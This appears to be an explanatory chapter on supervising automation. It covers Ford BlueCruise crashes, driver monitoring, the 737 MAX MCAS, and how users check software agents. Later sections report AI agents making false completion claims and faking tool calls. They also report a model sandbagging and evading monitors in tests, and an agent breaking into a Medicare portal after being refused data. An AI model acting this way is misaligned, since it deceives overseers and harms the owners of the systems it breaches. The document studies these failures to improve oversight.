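Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls the speed on mapped motorways. In its hands-free mode, the driver can let go of the wheel but must keep watching the road, and the ten-second rule does not apply. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away.

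At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February, a driver in San Antonio was following directions to a charging station. A Honda was stopped in his lane, and he had a clear view of it for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. A driver ahead of him had seen it and changed lanes.

A camera on the steering column monitors the driver's eyes. If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds straight, the car shows a message and, unless the driver is looking at the instrument display, sounds a chime. If the driver still does not look up, the car gives a continuous sound, then a signal the driver can feel. If that fails too, the car slows to 10 km/h or stops. In principle, this is a reasonable way to handle a driver who does not respond.

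But the timer restarts whenever the camera detects a 0.2-second glance at the road. A driver who repeatedly looked at a screen for 4.8 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds would never trigger an alert, although she would be looking away 96% of the time.

The San Antonio driver got alerts 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. At the, second alert, the Honda was nearly 900 feet ahead. He got no further alerts. In the last five seconds he looked mainly at the centre screen, and glanced at the road three times for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system recorded him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, which is a clear example of a badly calibrated confidence figure.

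In Philadelphia on 3 March, a 23-year-old woman was driving at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone. She had been drinking and had used cannabis. She got one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. A picture from the monitoring camera shows her holding a dark object above the wheel, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using her phone. Because the phone was in line with the road, the system classified her as attentive, with high confidence.

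This car also recorded what its forward sensors detected. The system rates its confidence in a detected vehicle from 0 to 5, and automatic emergency braking requires a 5.

| Time before impact | What the car had detected ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 71 metres away, confidence 0 |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | No vehicle |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 15 metres away, confidence 0 |
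| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle 8 metres away, confidence 0 |
| 0.2 seconds to impact | Collision warning triggered, though possibly too late to sound |

A picture taken one second before the crash shows the stopped car about 100 feet away and what appears to be a person beside it. The sensors' list of vehicles was empty at that moment. The system did not register a stationary vehicle until 0.4 seconds before the impact, so neither a better warning sound nor a display of the system's confidence could have helped the driver. The moving vehicle it had registered earlier was about five metres to the right, so showing low confidence in that detection would not have pointed her to the stopped car. Investigators could not make the same comparison for San Antonio because that car's module failed to record the crash.

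### What Ford's drivers were told

Ford had reason to expect this behaviour. Above 65 mph, its adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that it wanted to avoid false alarms, since radar and cameras can mistake signs, bridges and other roadside objects for stopped cars, and sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. The base-rate problem is at its worst here, because a car passes many signs and bridges for every stopped car it meets in its lane. Ford also did not expect the emergency braking of the time to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle when the approaching car was travelling fast in the dark.

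The owner's manual mentions neither limit. It does warn that the car may not detect vehicles without tail lights at night, and that cruise control is not a system for avoiding crashes. It also tells drivers, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times," but doesn't give the most important reason for this. After months of watching the car slow down behind moving traffic, a driver could easily conclude that it would also slow down for a stopped car.

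One Ford research programme recorded speed, driving mode and alerts every second on the mapped roads. Another recorded when drivers in a random sample of cars looked away or received an alert, and Ford could in principle have used it to look for drivers who kept restarting the timer with very short glances. Both cars that crashed were in both programmes, but Ford did not learn of either crash through them. It learned of the first from the driver's post on an internet forum two weeks later, and of the second when the NTSB called after a month.

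The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the system, with the car's failure to detect the Honda as a contributing factor. It attributed the Philadelphia crash to the driver's impairment from alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction and misuse of the system. It also blamed the driver's speed, and Ford for allowing it. BlueCruise would hold a set speed far above the limit, and its optional speed assistance allowed up to 20 mph over.

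It asked Ford to detect many short distractions over a longer period, to distinguish between drivers looking at the road and at a phone in front of it, and to time its alerts so that drivers look away as briefly as possible. It also wanted emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is in use, though neither driver had switched the braking off.

Skores, in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, quotes a Ford spokesperson's reply that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that the company would seriously consider the recommendations. The reply is accurate but does not answer the criticism, because Ford had designed the timer to restart after 0.2 seconds and the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles.

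The head of the NTSB went further than the report's findings about Ford. Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn’t improve safety* (2026) reports her view that hands-free driving systems are convenient but do not make driving safer, because people who use them are much more likely to look at phones and screens. The two crashes show that a driver can satisfy the monitoring system without paying enough attention to notice a stopped car, but they cannot establish her broader claim.

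Ford could at least tell drivers about the limit when it applies. When someone sets a speed above 65 mph, the display could read "Car will not slow for stopped vehicles". The message would need careful testing, because a driver who saw it only above 65 mph might assume that the car always stops below that speed, when this still depends on the sensors. The message would have done little for a drunk driver holding a phone. Ford could instead disable hands-free mode above 65 mph, which would close the gap it deliberately left in the cruise control and give the sensors and the driver more time. The NTSB has asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines that tie the maximum speed of such systems to what they can detect and handle.

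## Explaining the system before it is used

Before using a system, operators should learn its permanent limits, what information it uses and ignores, how it moves from one mode to another and how it fails. There is little time to explain this during operation, when the display mainly has to show what is changing.

Pilots learn these things in training and from manuals. Drivers may never open the manual, but they all learn the product's name.

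### Telling people what an aid takes into account

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) tested the value of such advance explanations in two online experiments with psychology students. Each student steered a simulated ship to avoid another, with advice from an aid called Caskade. The students had learned the collision rule of turning right and passing behind the other ship, but sometimes a left turn was better.

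In a 2020 study, Caskade weighed only safety and efficiency, and students often rejected its advice to turn left. For the first new experiment, the researchers added the collision rule as a third factor with equal weight and told the 72 students about all three. If Caskade still recommended a left turn, the students could infer that the recommendation already accounted for the rule and that the other two factors outweighed it.

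The students accepted 61% of the correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues compare this with 48% in 2020 and conclude that the explanation helped. That conclusion is shaky, because every student in the new experiment received the explanation, and the aid itself had changed since 2020. The paper's introduction also gives the earlier figure as 63%, perhaps counting different trials, and by that measure there was no improvement. According to the abstract, the explanation led to better performance, but Pharmer and colleagues concede in the general discussion that the ships passed no further apart than in 2020.

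More promisingly, students accepted 68% of Caskade's wrong advice, compared with 85% in the earlier study. This matters because an explanation that only makes people agree more often does harm whenever the aid is wrong. However, Caskade gave each student wrong advice only four times, and the two studies are no easier to compare on this measure.

In the second experiment, all 56 students received the explanation. Half of them also saw Caskade's confidence in each recommendation, which was lower for harder problems.

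| Problem | Confidence shown | Recommendations that were right | Recommendations accepted, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 9 of 9 | 81% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 7 of 12 | 64% |

The confidence figures made no significant difference to how much advice the students accepted, how safely they steered or how much they trusted the aid. One reason may be that the figures understated the differences in reliability. Advice on easy problems was always right, but Caskade never showed more than 80% confidence in it. Another may be that even the least confident advice was more often right than wrong, the same problem that limited Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft's confidence labels.

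Neither experiment therefore shows what effect the explanation had. To find out, researchers would have to give two groups the same aid and explain it to only one group.

### First descriptions and experience

In *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, Beggiato and Krems (2013) gave three groups of drivers different descriptions of the same system. One description was correct, one left out the system's problems, and one added problems that never occurred. The 51 drivers then drove the same 56 km of motorway in a simulator three times within six weeks.

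The drivers also worked on a visual task during each drive. The researchers used it to measure awareness, since a driver who expects trouble should pay less attention to such a task. Beggiato's dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports that drivers with the correct description cut back on the task when a situation arose that the system might not handle. Those with the idealised description did so only after the system had failed them once, and their trust fell over the three drives and did not recover. The correctly informed drivers met the same failures but trusted the system more each time.

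Experience largely corrected the false descriptions, and all three groups' mental models moved towards the correct one. The drivers who had read about imaginary problems gradually forgot them, and their trust rose from a lower starting point.

Drivers forget problems they have not experienced, which is useful if the problems are imaginary but not if they are real. In Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues' *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, 15 drivers read about adaptive cruise control in the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times on real roads. Their learning and trust levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km. Limits they had read about but not experienced tended to disappear from their mental models.

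A driver can easily cover 185 km without coming across a stopped car in her lane. By then she may feel that she knows the system, though she is already forgetting the warning about stopped cars. The dissertation recommends periodic reminders on the car's display. Neither study tested reminders, but a message that appears when the limit applies, like the one suggested for Ford's cars, would also remind the driver.

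The dissertation also concludes that the more information drivers get about possible problems, the better in the long run. The results support telling drivers about real problems, but they don't show that drivers will take in forty pages of warnings. Participants in an experiment also read what the researchers give them, while owners may not read the warnings they get.

Other research suggests that drivers' understanding of a system affects their behaviour. *Beyond adaptive cruise control and lane centering control* describes a survey in which drivers who were unaware or unsure of the limits of cruise control were more willing to use it beyond those limits. In Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues' *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015), drivers' mental models influenced how they reacted when the system failed, but their trust in it did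 not. A manufacturer that measures only trust could therefore fail to identify the drivers who are least prepared for a failure.

### What a name promises

A product name is also a description, and often the first one a driver encounters. *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which asked 2,005 US drivers what would be safe to do while using one of five driver-assistance systems. Interviewers gave only the system's name, not its brand. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, according to NOLN's *IIHS Report* (2019). Tesla's manual, however, called the steering function a "hands-on feature", as the IIHS president pointed out in Insurance Journal (2019).

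Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla's Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* reports Tesla's objection that the survey was not representative of Tesla owners. The objection is fair if the 48% is used to estimate how many owners are confused. The point about names still holds, because every owner was once a buyer who had only heard of the system, and some people borrow a Tesla without ever owning one.

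IIHS later surveyed users of such systems. *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* reports that users of Cadillac's Super Cruise were the most likely to say that the system made an otherwise unsafe activity safe, and users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist the least likely. IIHS suspects that names and marketing contributed, but the survey cannot isolate the effect of the name, because Super Cruise does let drivers take their hands off the wheel and the groups of owners differed in other ways, including the share of men.

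In December 2025 the California Department of Motor Vehicles ruled that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" was misleading and broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the second name. By February 2026 it had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and so avoided a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). It has also sued to overturn the ruling (heise online, *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*).

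Britain will reserve certain words for vehicles that can legally drive themselves, under regulations that take effect on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. Morgan Lewis' *New Restrictions on Advertising Self-Driving Vehicles in the UK* (2026) lists eight terms, including "self-driving", "driverless" and "drive itself". The list does not include "Autopilot", although that is the name for which there is survey evidence. Using "Autopilot" in marketing might still be an offence under the underlying Act, which separately prohibits marketing that is likely to confuse people about what a vehicle can do.

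In early October 2026 Tesla began calling its system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, while keeping "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the US, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the driver remains responsible at all times. The new name is better, but little else on the German page had changed, according to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026). Tesla still promises there that the car will drive its owner almost anywhere under supervision, and the page ends with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

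A driver can learn little from even a good name beyond the fact that she is still responsible. She cannot learn from "Assisted", for example, which hazards the car fails to detect.

### What the 737 MAX crews were missing

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when experts lack the explanation they need. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was meant to make the aircraft handle like the previous generation of 737s. A sensor on each side of the aircraft measured the *angle of attack*, which indicates how high the nose is relative to the airflow, but MCAS relied on only one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser to push it down.

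Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' operating manual, so the crew of Lion Air flight 610 did not know about it when the left sensor failed in October 2018. Barshi and colleagues describe how the captain's control column began to shake as the aircraft lifted off, which normally warns of an imminent stall, and kept shaking throughout the flight. Within seconds of liftoff, alerts showed that the left and right readings for altitude and airspeed differed, as did the pressures in the system that gives the column its feel. The crew had to work out for themselves which side's readings were right.

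None of these alerts identified the faulty sensor. Boeing had intended to provide an alert for when the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but because of a software mistake it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which this aircraft lacked.

All this happened before MCAS activated. The crew then retracted the flaps, which armed MCAS without their knowledge, and it began pushing the nose down. The captain extended the flaps slightly and corrected the trim with switches on his control column. According to Barshi and colleagues, if the flaps had stayed out, MCAS would not have acted again and the aircraft could have landed safely. But the crew retracted the flaps again, and the published cockpit transcript contains no discussion of this.

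MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the captain corrected the trim each time without mentioning it. He then handed control to the first officer, who may not have known how much the captain had been correcting. The first officer did not correct enough, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The crew needed several pieces of information, and a manual could have supplied only some of them:

| What they needed to know | Where it belonged |
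|---|---|
| MCAS exists, and can push the nose down repeatedly | Manual and training |
| Pulling the column back will not stop it, but the trim switches interrupt it | Training, with practice |
| It does not act while the flaps are out | Manual and training |
| The left sensor disagrees with the right one | Display |
| MCAS is moving the stabiliser now | Display |

Pilots who had read about MCAS would still have had to recognise it amid a false stall warning and three other alerts. But an indication that MCAS was moving the stabiliser would have meant little to a pilot who had never heard of it.

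The second crash suggests that telling crews about MCAS was not enough. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed in March 2019, supposedly knew about MCAS and had refreshed their training in how to disable it. The crash is not a clean test of documentation, because a crew may know a procedure but be unable to carry it out in time at low altitude.

When the US Federal Aviation Administration allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020, it required changes to the MCAS logic, the display and pilot training. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The alert that had been missing now works on every aircraft, and pilots practise the relevant failures in a simulator. The logic change is probably the most important.

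### Recipes and structure

Training can teach pilots a procedure as a recipe, such as "if the trim runs away, switch off the motor", or it can teach them the structure of the system, that is, which systems control the motor and what stops each of them.

Recipes are quick to teach and easy to test, but a pilot has to recognise the situation that calls for one. MCAS pushed the nose down in bursts that stopped when the captain used his trim switches, so it did not look like a motor that kept running. Structural knowledge would have helped more with the flaps, because a pilot who knew that MCAS works only with the flaps retracted would have had a reason to leave them extended, even if no checklist mentioned it. Sarter's trainees on the 737-300, who had learned recipes for standard tasks, had trouble with this sort of reasoning.

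However, structural knowledge is hard to use in an emergency. Barshi and colleagues explain that fear reduces working memory, which makes it hard to reason through a complex problem. When the Lion Air captain called for steps that the first officer should have known by heart, the first officer did not respond, and then had trouble finding the checklist. In an emergency, a pilot needs a short, well-practised recipe to keep the aircraft flying until there is time to think.

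Training should therefore include both and have pilots practise choosing between them. An instructor could simulate runaway trim twice, once where moving the column stops it and once where it does not, and ask the pilot after each failure what was moving the stabiliser. The accident shows that the two kinds of knowledge are useful at different moments, but it can't show that structural training would have worked, since the crew had not received it for MCAS.

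### When an update makes the explanation false

An explanation that is true when the operator learns it can be false a month later. It can also be true of only some versions of the software, as the pilots in Sarter and Woods' survey found with their typing formats.

Car software can differ by country as well as by date. The version of Tesla's system that Dutch regulators approved can exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%, according to a Reuters report that Lambert cites. Germany wants to limit the excess to 10%, and Lambert expects Tesla will have to change the software to comply. A driver who has learned how fast her car goes by itself would then have to learn its new speeds.

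That change would at least be easy to explain, because an engineer would have to alter a known number. Retraining a learned system can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. Developers who improve a car's recognition of cyclists may make it worse at recognising stopped lorries, and if they do not notice, they will leave this out of the release notes.

Developers can guard against this by turning each claim in the manual into a test. If the manual states that the car slows for a stopped vehicle in daylight at up to 80 km/h, they can run every new version through a fixed set of such scenes before release. If the car fails a test, they have to correct either the software or the manual. The tests cover only claims written in the manual, and a few hundred scenes will not reveal a rare failure. Vaguer claims, such as "may not detect stopped vehicles", stay true through more updates but give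 the driver less to act on.

Improvements also need explaining. Suppose a car used to miss half of all stopped vehicles and now misses one in twenty. The driver will see it detect them far more often and, if Beggiato's findings apply, will forget the remaining limit sooner. After an update, the car should therefore display its remaining limits as well as what has improved. Each person who uses the car should see this before their next drive, and only for changes that affect what they have to do.

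Airlines can keep a new version of a system out of service until their pilots have learned it. Users of software agents have no such protection if a company replaces the language model but keeps the product's name. Someone who has learned that her agent asks before deleting files cannot assume that the new model will do the same. Developers who want to promise this should enforce it in the software that controls the agent's permissions, where a change of model will not affect it.

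## Making sense of what software agents report

Software that enforces permissions limits what an agent can do, but the user still has to find out what it did. Someone who asks an agent to repair a website may go to lunch and come back to a short message that the repair is finished. She can usually see more than that message if she looks:

| What the user sees | Who produces it | What it omits | How it can mislead |
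|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The agent, before it starts | Problems and choices that come up during the work | The agent may drop steps without mentioning it |
| Live activity trace | The surrounding software records the commands, and the agent often adds descriptions | Why a result matters | People skim long traces, and a description may not match the command |
| Visible reasoning | The agent, often in shortened form | Influences the agent did not mention | It looks like a full explanation of the agent's choices |
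| Request for permission | The surrounding software, which shows the action the agent proposes | The effects of the action, and earlier actions it builds on | A routine-looking command can run a harmful script |
| Changed files | The surrounding software, which compares the files before and after | Effects elsewhere, such as sent emails | A sensible-looking change may not solve the problem |
| Final summary | The agent | Most of the work | The agent may report a success that it never checked |

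The surrounding software records the commands and the changed files, but the plan, the reasoning and the summary are the agent's own account.

A record is independent only if the agent cannot write to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

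*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares plans, logs and final messages from real coding sessions. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents dropped an average of 28% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to correct the work later when the agent had departed from its plan, so a departure is not a bad sign in itself. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan instead of the work. The comparison is rough, since it sorts everything into six types of action and the median message made only four claims. Still, a user who has approved a plan should not take a matching report as evidence that the agent followed the plan.

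### How often the final report is wrong

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real coding sessions against the records of the work. They found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true. For example, an agent that tests one case and reports that the whole feature works could be right, but one test isn't enough for the user to know that.

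The same study examined 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent, repairing a database with missing tables, added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new code skipped every block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did. The list of changed files would have shown a real edit, so the user could find the fault only by running the program or reading the code closely.

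Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve such a problem. This average covers only problems that users noticed, which may differ from those that nobody challenged.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give other examples. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but its log contained no command that would have done so.

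Smyth and colleagues tested whether agents admit when they have not finished. They planted defects in collections of files, such as a payments program or a set of mathematical proofs, and asked agents built on 12 models to review the files. The files fitted within each model's memory limit. The researchers also asked for a report on how the review had been scoped, which gave the agents an obvious place to mention any gaps.

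In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, it claimed to have read everything, and in another 27% it did not mention that it had left anything unread. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 342 of 1,055 (32%) |
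| Agent skipped files and claimed a complete review | 720 of 1,237 (58%) |
| Agent skipped files and did not mention it | 273 of 650 (42%) |
| Agent skipped files and admitted it | 367 of 478 (77%) |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users would know that someone still had to check the remaining files. A user falsely told that the review was complete would have no reason to look further. Even a true claim to have opened every file is weak evidence of a thorough review, because in 18% of those runs the agent had read less than half of the lines.

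These rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work. The researchers used large, complicated collections of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also tested only five tasks.

AI companies know about the problem. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models, which describe the models' abilities and risks, include measurements of false completion claims. In the card for Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from *subagents*, helper agents that it gives part of the work to, without verifying them. In the experiment, requiring agents to use subagents made them open more files, but they failed to disclose the gap in at least 83% of the reviews that were still incomplete.

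OpenAI said an earlier model, o3, made false claims because its training had rewarded answers that only looked successful. It then gave the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, and 94% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training still rewards models for appearing to finish tasks, but their experiment could not test this.

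### What accurate reports leave out

A report can also omit what the user needs without containing any false claims. In Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, the final message mentioned only about one action in eleven. This is less serious than it sounds, because users don't need to be told about every file the agent opened.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, used a more informative measure. They wrote 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks, such as what had failed and what risks remained, and had language models answer them from different amounts of material. Because the readers were models, the scores show what information the material contained, not how much a busy person would take in.

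| Material | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A structured summary | 3,015 | 45% |
| The agent's reports so far | 6,564 | 52% |
| Everything shown in the terminal | 25,477 | 74% |
| The full record | – | 93% |

In one task, the agent found that a user who changed her password and then visited the site from another device might get a server error instead of being logged out. It did not mention this in its reports.

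When Xu and colleagues asked the agents such questions directly, the agents answered 94% of them correctly. Asking therefore works well, but only for a user who knows what to ask. A general request for risks was not enough. The agent was told to assess the remaining risks before it wrote the last reports in each session, yet a reader with only the reports still scored 35 points lower than one with the full record, even when the repair had succeeded.

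Most often, the reports mentioned the relevant event but gave too little detail. Adding the evidence behind an event raised the score by 19 points, while adding only a mention of it made no difference. The researchers chose that evidence with the correct answers in front of them, so an agent writing its own report would probably gain less. Even so, "fixed a problem with the tests" is clearly less useful to a supervisor than the name of the test and what was wrong with it.

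Shortcuts are particularly easy to leave out of a report, because the result may look finished. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that scores answers. The instructions require an exact match with the correct answer, but the program also accepts answers with a similar meaning. The scores go up, but they no longer measure exact matches. The researchers planted 500 changes of behaviour like this in existing programs, choosing only those that the programs' own tests did not detect. A truthful report that all tests passed would not have revealed any of them.

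Software can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record of the work. It scored 93% on a measure that balances false alarms against missed problems, about 13 points more than the same model when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. Undisclosed decisions are harder to find because the report contains no statement about them to check. Sun and colleagues gave eight models the records of real sessions, up to the point where a user objected to a decision the agent had made. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any measure of how well they identified the decision and the evidence for it.

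### Whether visible reasoning can be trusted

Some products display the agent's reasoning as it works, but users may see very little of it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found reasoning text in about one session in nine. The text had a median length of 40 characters, which suggests that it was a summary.

Longer reasoning can also leave out what drove the answer. Smyth and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and others on this problem, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*.

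OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and sometimes carry out sabotage that OpenAI's internal monitors missed. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It stresses that these results come largely from tests that told the model to evade its monitors, so they show what Astra is capable of rather than how it usually behaves.

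OpenAI considers Astra better behaved overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That is encouraging, but a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may raise fewer flags just because the reasoning reveals less. Monitors that also examine the agent's actions are less likely to miss misbehaviour for this reason.

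Users can still learn something from an agent's reasoning. For example, if the agent writes that it could not find a price and will estimate one, the user should follow that up. But a user who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning has learned little.

### Approving plans and actions

Users can also check an agent before it acts, by approving its plan or its individual actions. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 employees of a technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 2026). Participants could edit the plan before the agent started and take over the browser at any time, and the agent needed their approval for irreversible actions.

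Even so, 16 of 31 completed attempts at the three set tasks gave a wrong result. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. In six attempts, it could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. Approving the plan could not have prevented this mistake, because the agent made the estimate later. The study had no comparison group without these controls, so it cannot show that they were useless. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite an experiment by He and others in which involving users in the planning did not lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

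Requests for permission come at the right time, but there are often too many of them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and becoming less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31, including some of the same incidents, the prompt had not given enough information. For example, a prompt might ask the user to approve "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

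One remedy is to ask only about actions that are hard to reverse. Of the 355,942 actions in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions, 1,148 matched a list of irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and its contents. Asking about only these would mean one prompt in every 310 actions, or about one for every five sessions, which is rare enough that people might read them. However, a list of commands would not catch a deletion inside a script, so the software also has to restrict which files a script can reach.

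*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes two other arrangements. In one, the agent carries out the actions it judges to fit the request and asks the user about the rest. In the other, the user sets standing rules in advance. Rules seem safer, because an agent that has misunderstood the request will also misjudge which actions fit it.

The prompt should describe the effect of the action and state whether the user can reverse it, as *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends. It may also need to include earlier actions. An agent might have permission to read customer records and to send email, but the user would want to know if it is about to email those records to somebody. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen that links each request to the earlier actions and shows their combined consequence.

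When refused permission, the practitioners' agents tended to look for another way to finish the task. They sometimes did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions.

### The Medicare portal

An agent that looked for another way into restricted data caused a diplomatic problem in 2026. OpenAI had an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, researching medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released by the Australian government:

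| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent fails to get non-public data from a health institute, then breaks into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public |
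| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it was sent |
| 14 September | They begin checking whether the weakness is real |
| 24 September | Australia makes the breach public |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find out what its agent had done, and another 29 days to tell the agency. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister's complaint about the delay. He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had not detected the breach.

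In its email, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records.

The records must have existed, because OpenAI found the incident by searching through them, but the review covered billions of runs, far more than people could read. A summary of the agent's findings on medical spending could have been accurate without mentioning how the agent got the data. An automatic alert when the agent was refused access and then tried another government system might have helped much sooner. By 3 September OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of Astra and similar models, including their full records and reasoning.

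### Checking finished work

Most users have only one agent's trace to read, but even that can be hard to check. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked 12 people to judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly, using three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. Each format came with different questions, so the formats may not explain the whole difference.

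People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows that the agent opened the right website but not that it misread the price. The list of assumptions was more useful because it could show, for instance, that the agent had assumed the family lived out of state and so did not qualify for the residents' discount.

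For the third study, the researchers added a list of requirements and assumptions to the ordinary trace, with links to the evidence. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the trace alone. The published averages imply the following results:

| | Trace alone | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
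| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster but did not find more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. Twelve people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The extra confidence may have come from the green ticks beside the requirements. The researchers placed the ticks by hand according to the agent's trace, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A better interface would tick only what the software had verified and mark the rest as the agent's claims.

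### Supervising several agents

Many participants in the first study wanted to leave an agent running while they did something else, and some people run several agents at once. Researchers who study teams of robots estimate how many machines one person can supervise with a number called *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long an agent can work usefully without attention. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to check on it and give it new instructions. If these are 10 minutes and 2 minutes, the fan-out, or the number of agents one person can manage at once, is 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6. While the first agent works for 10 minutes, the person can spend 2 minutes on each of five others.

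This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the agents need her one after another and that she can switch between them instantly. In practice, three may need her at once. One of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants said that if they did not check the agent immediately, "it's hard for me to go back".

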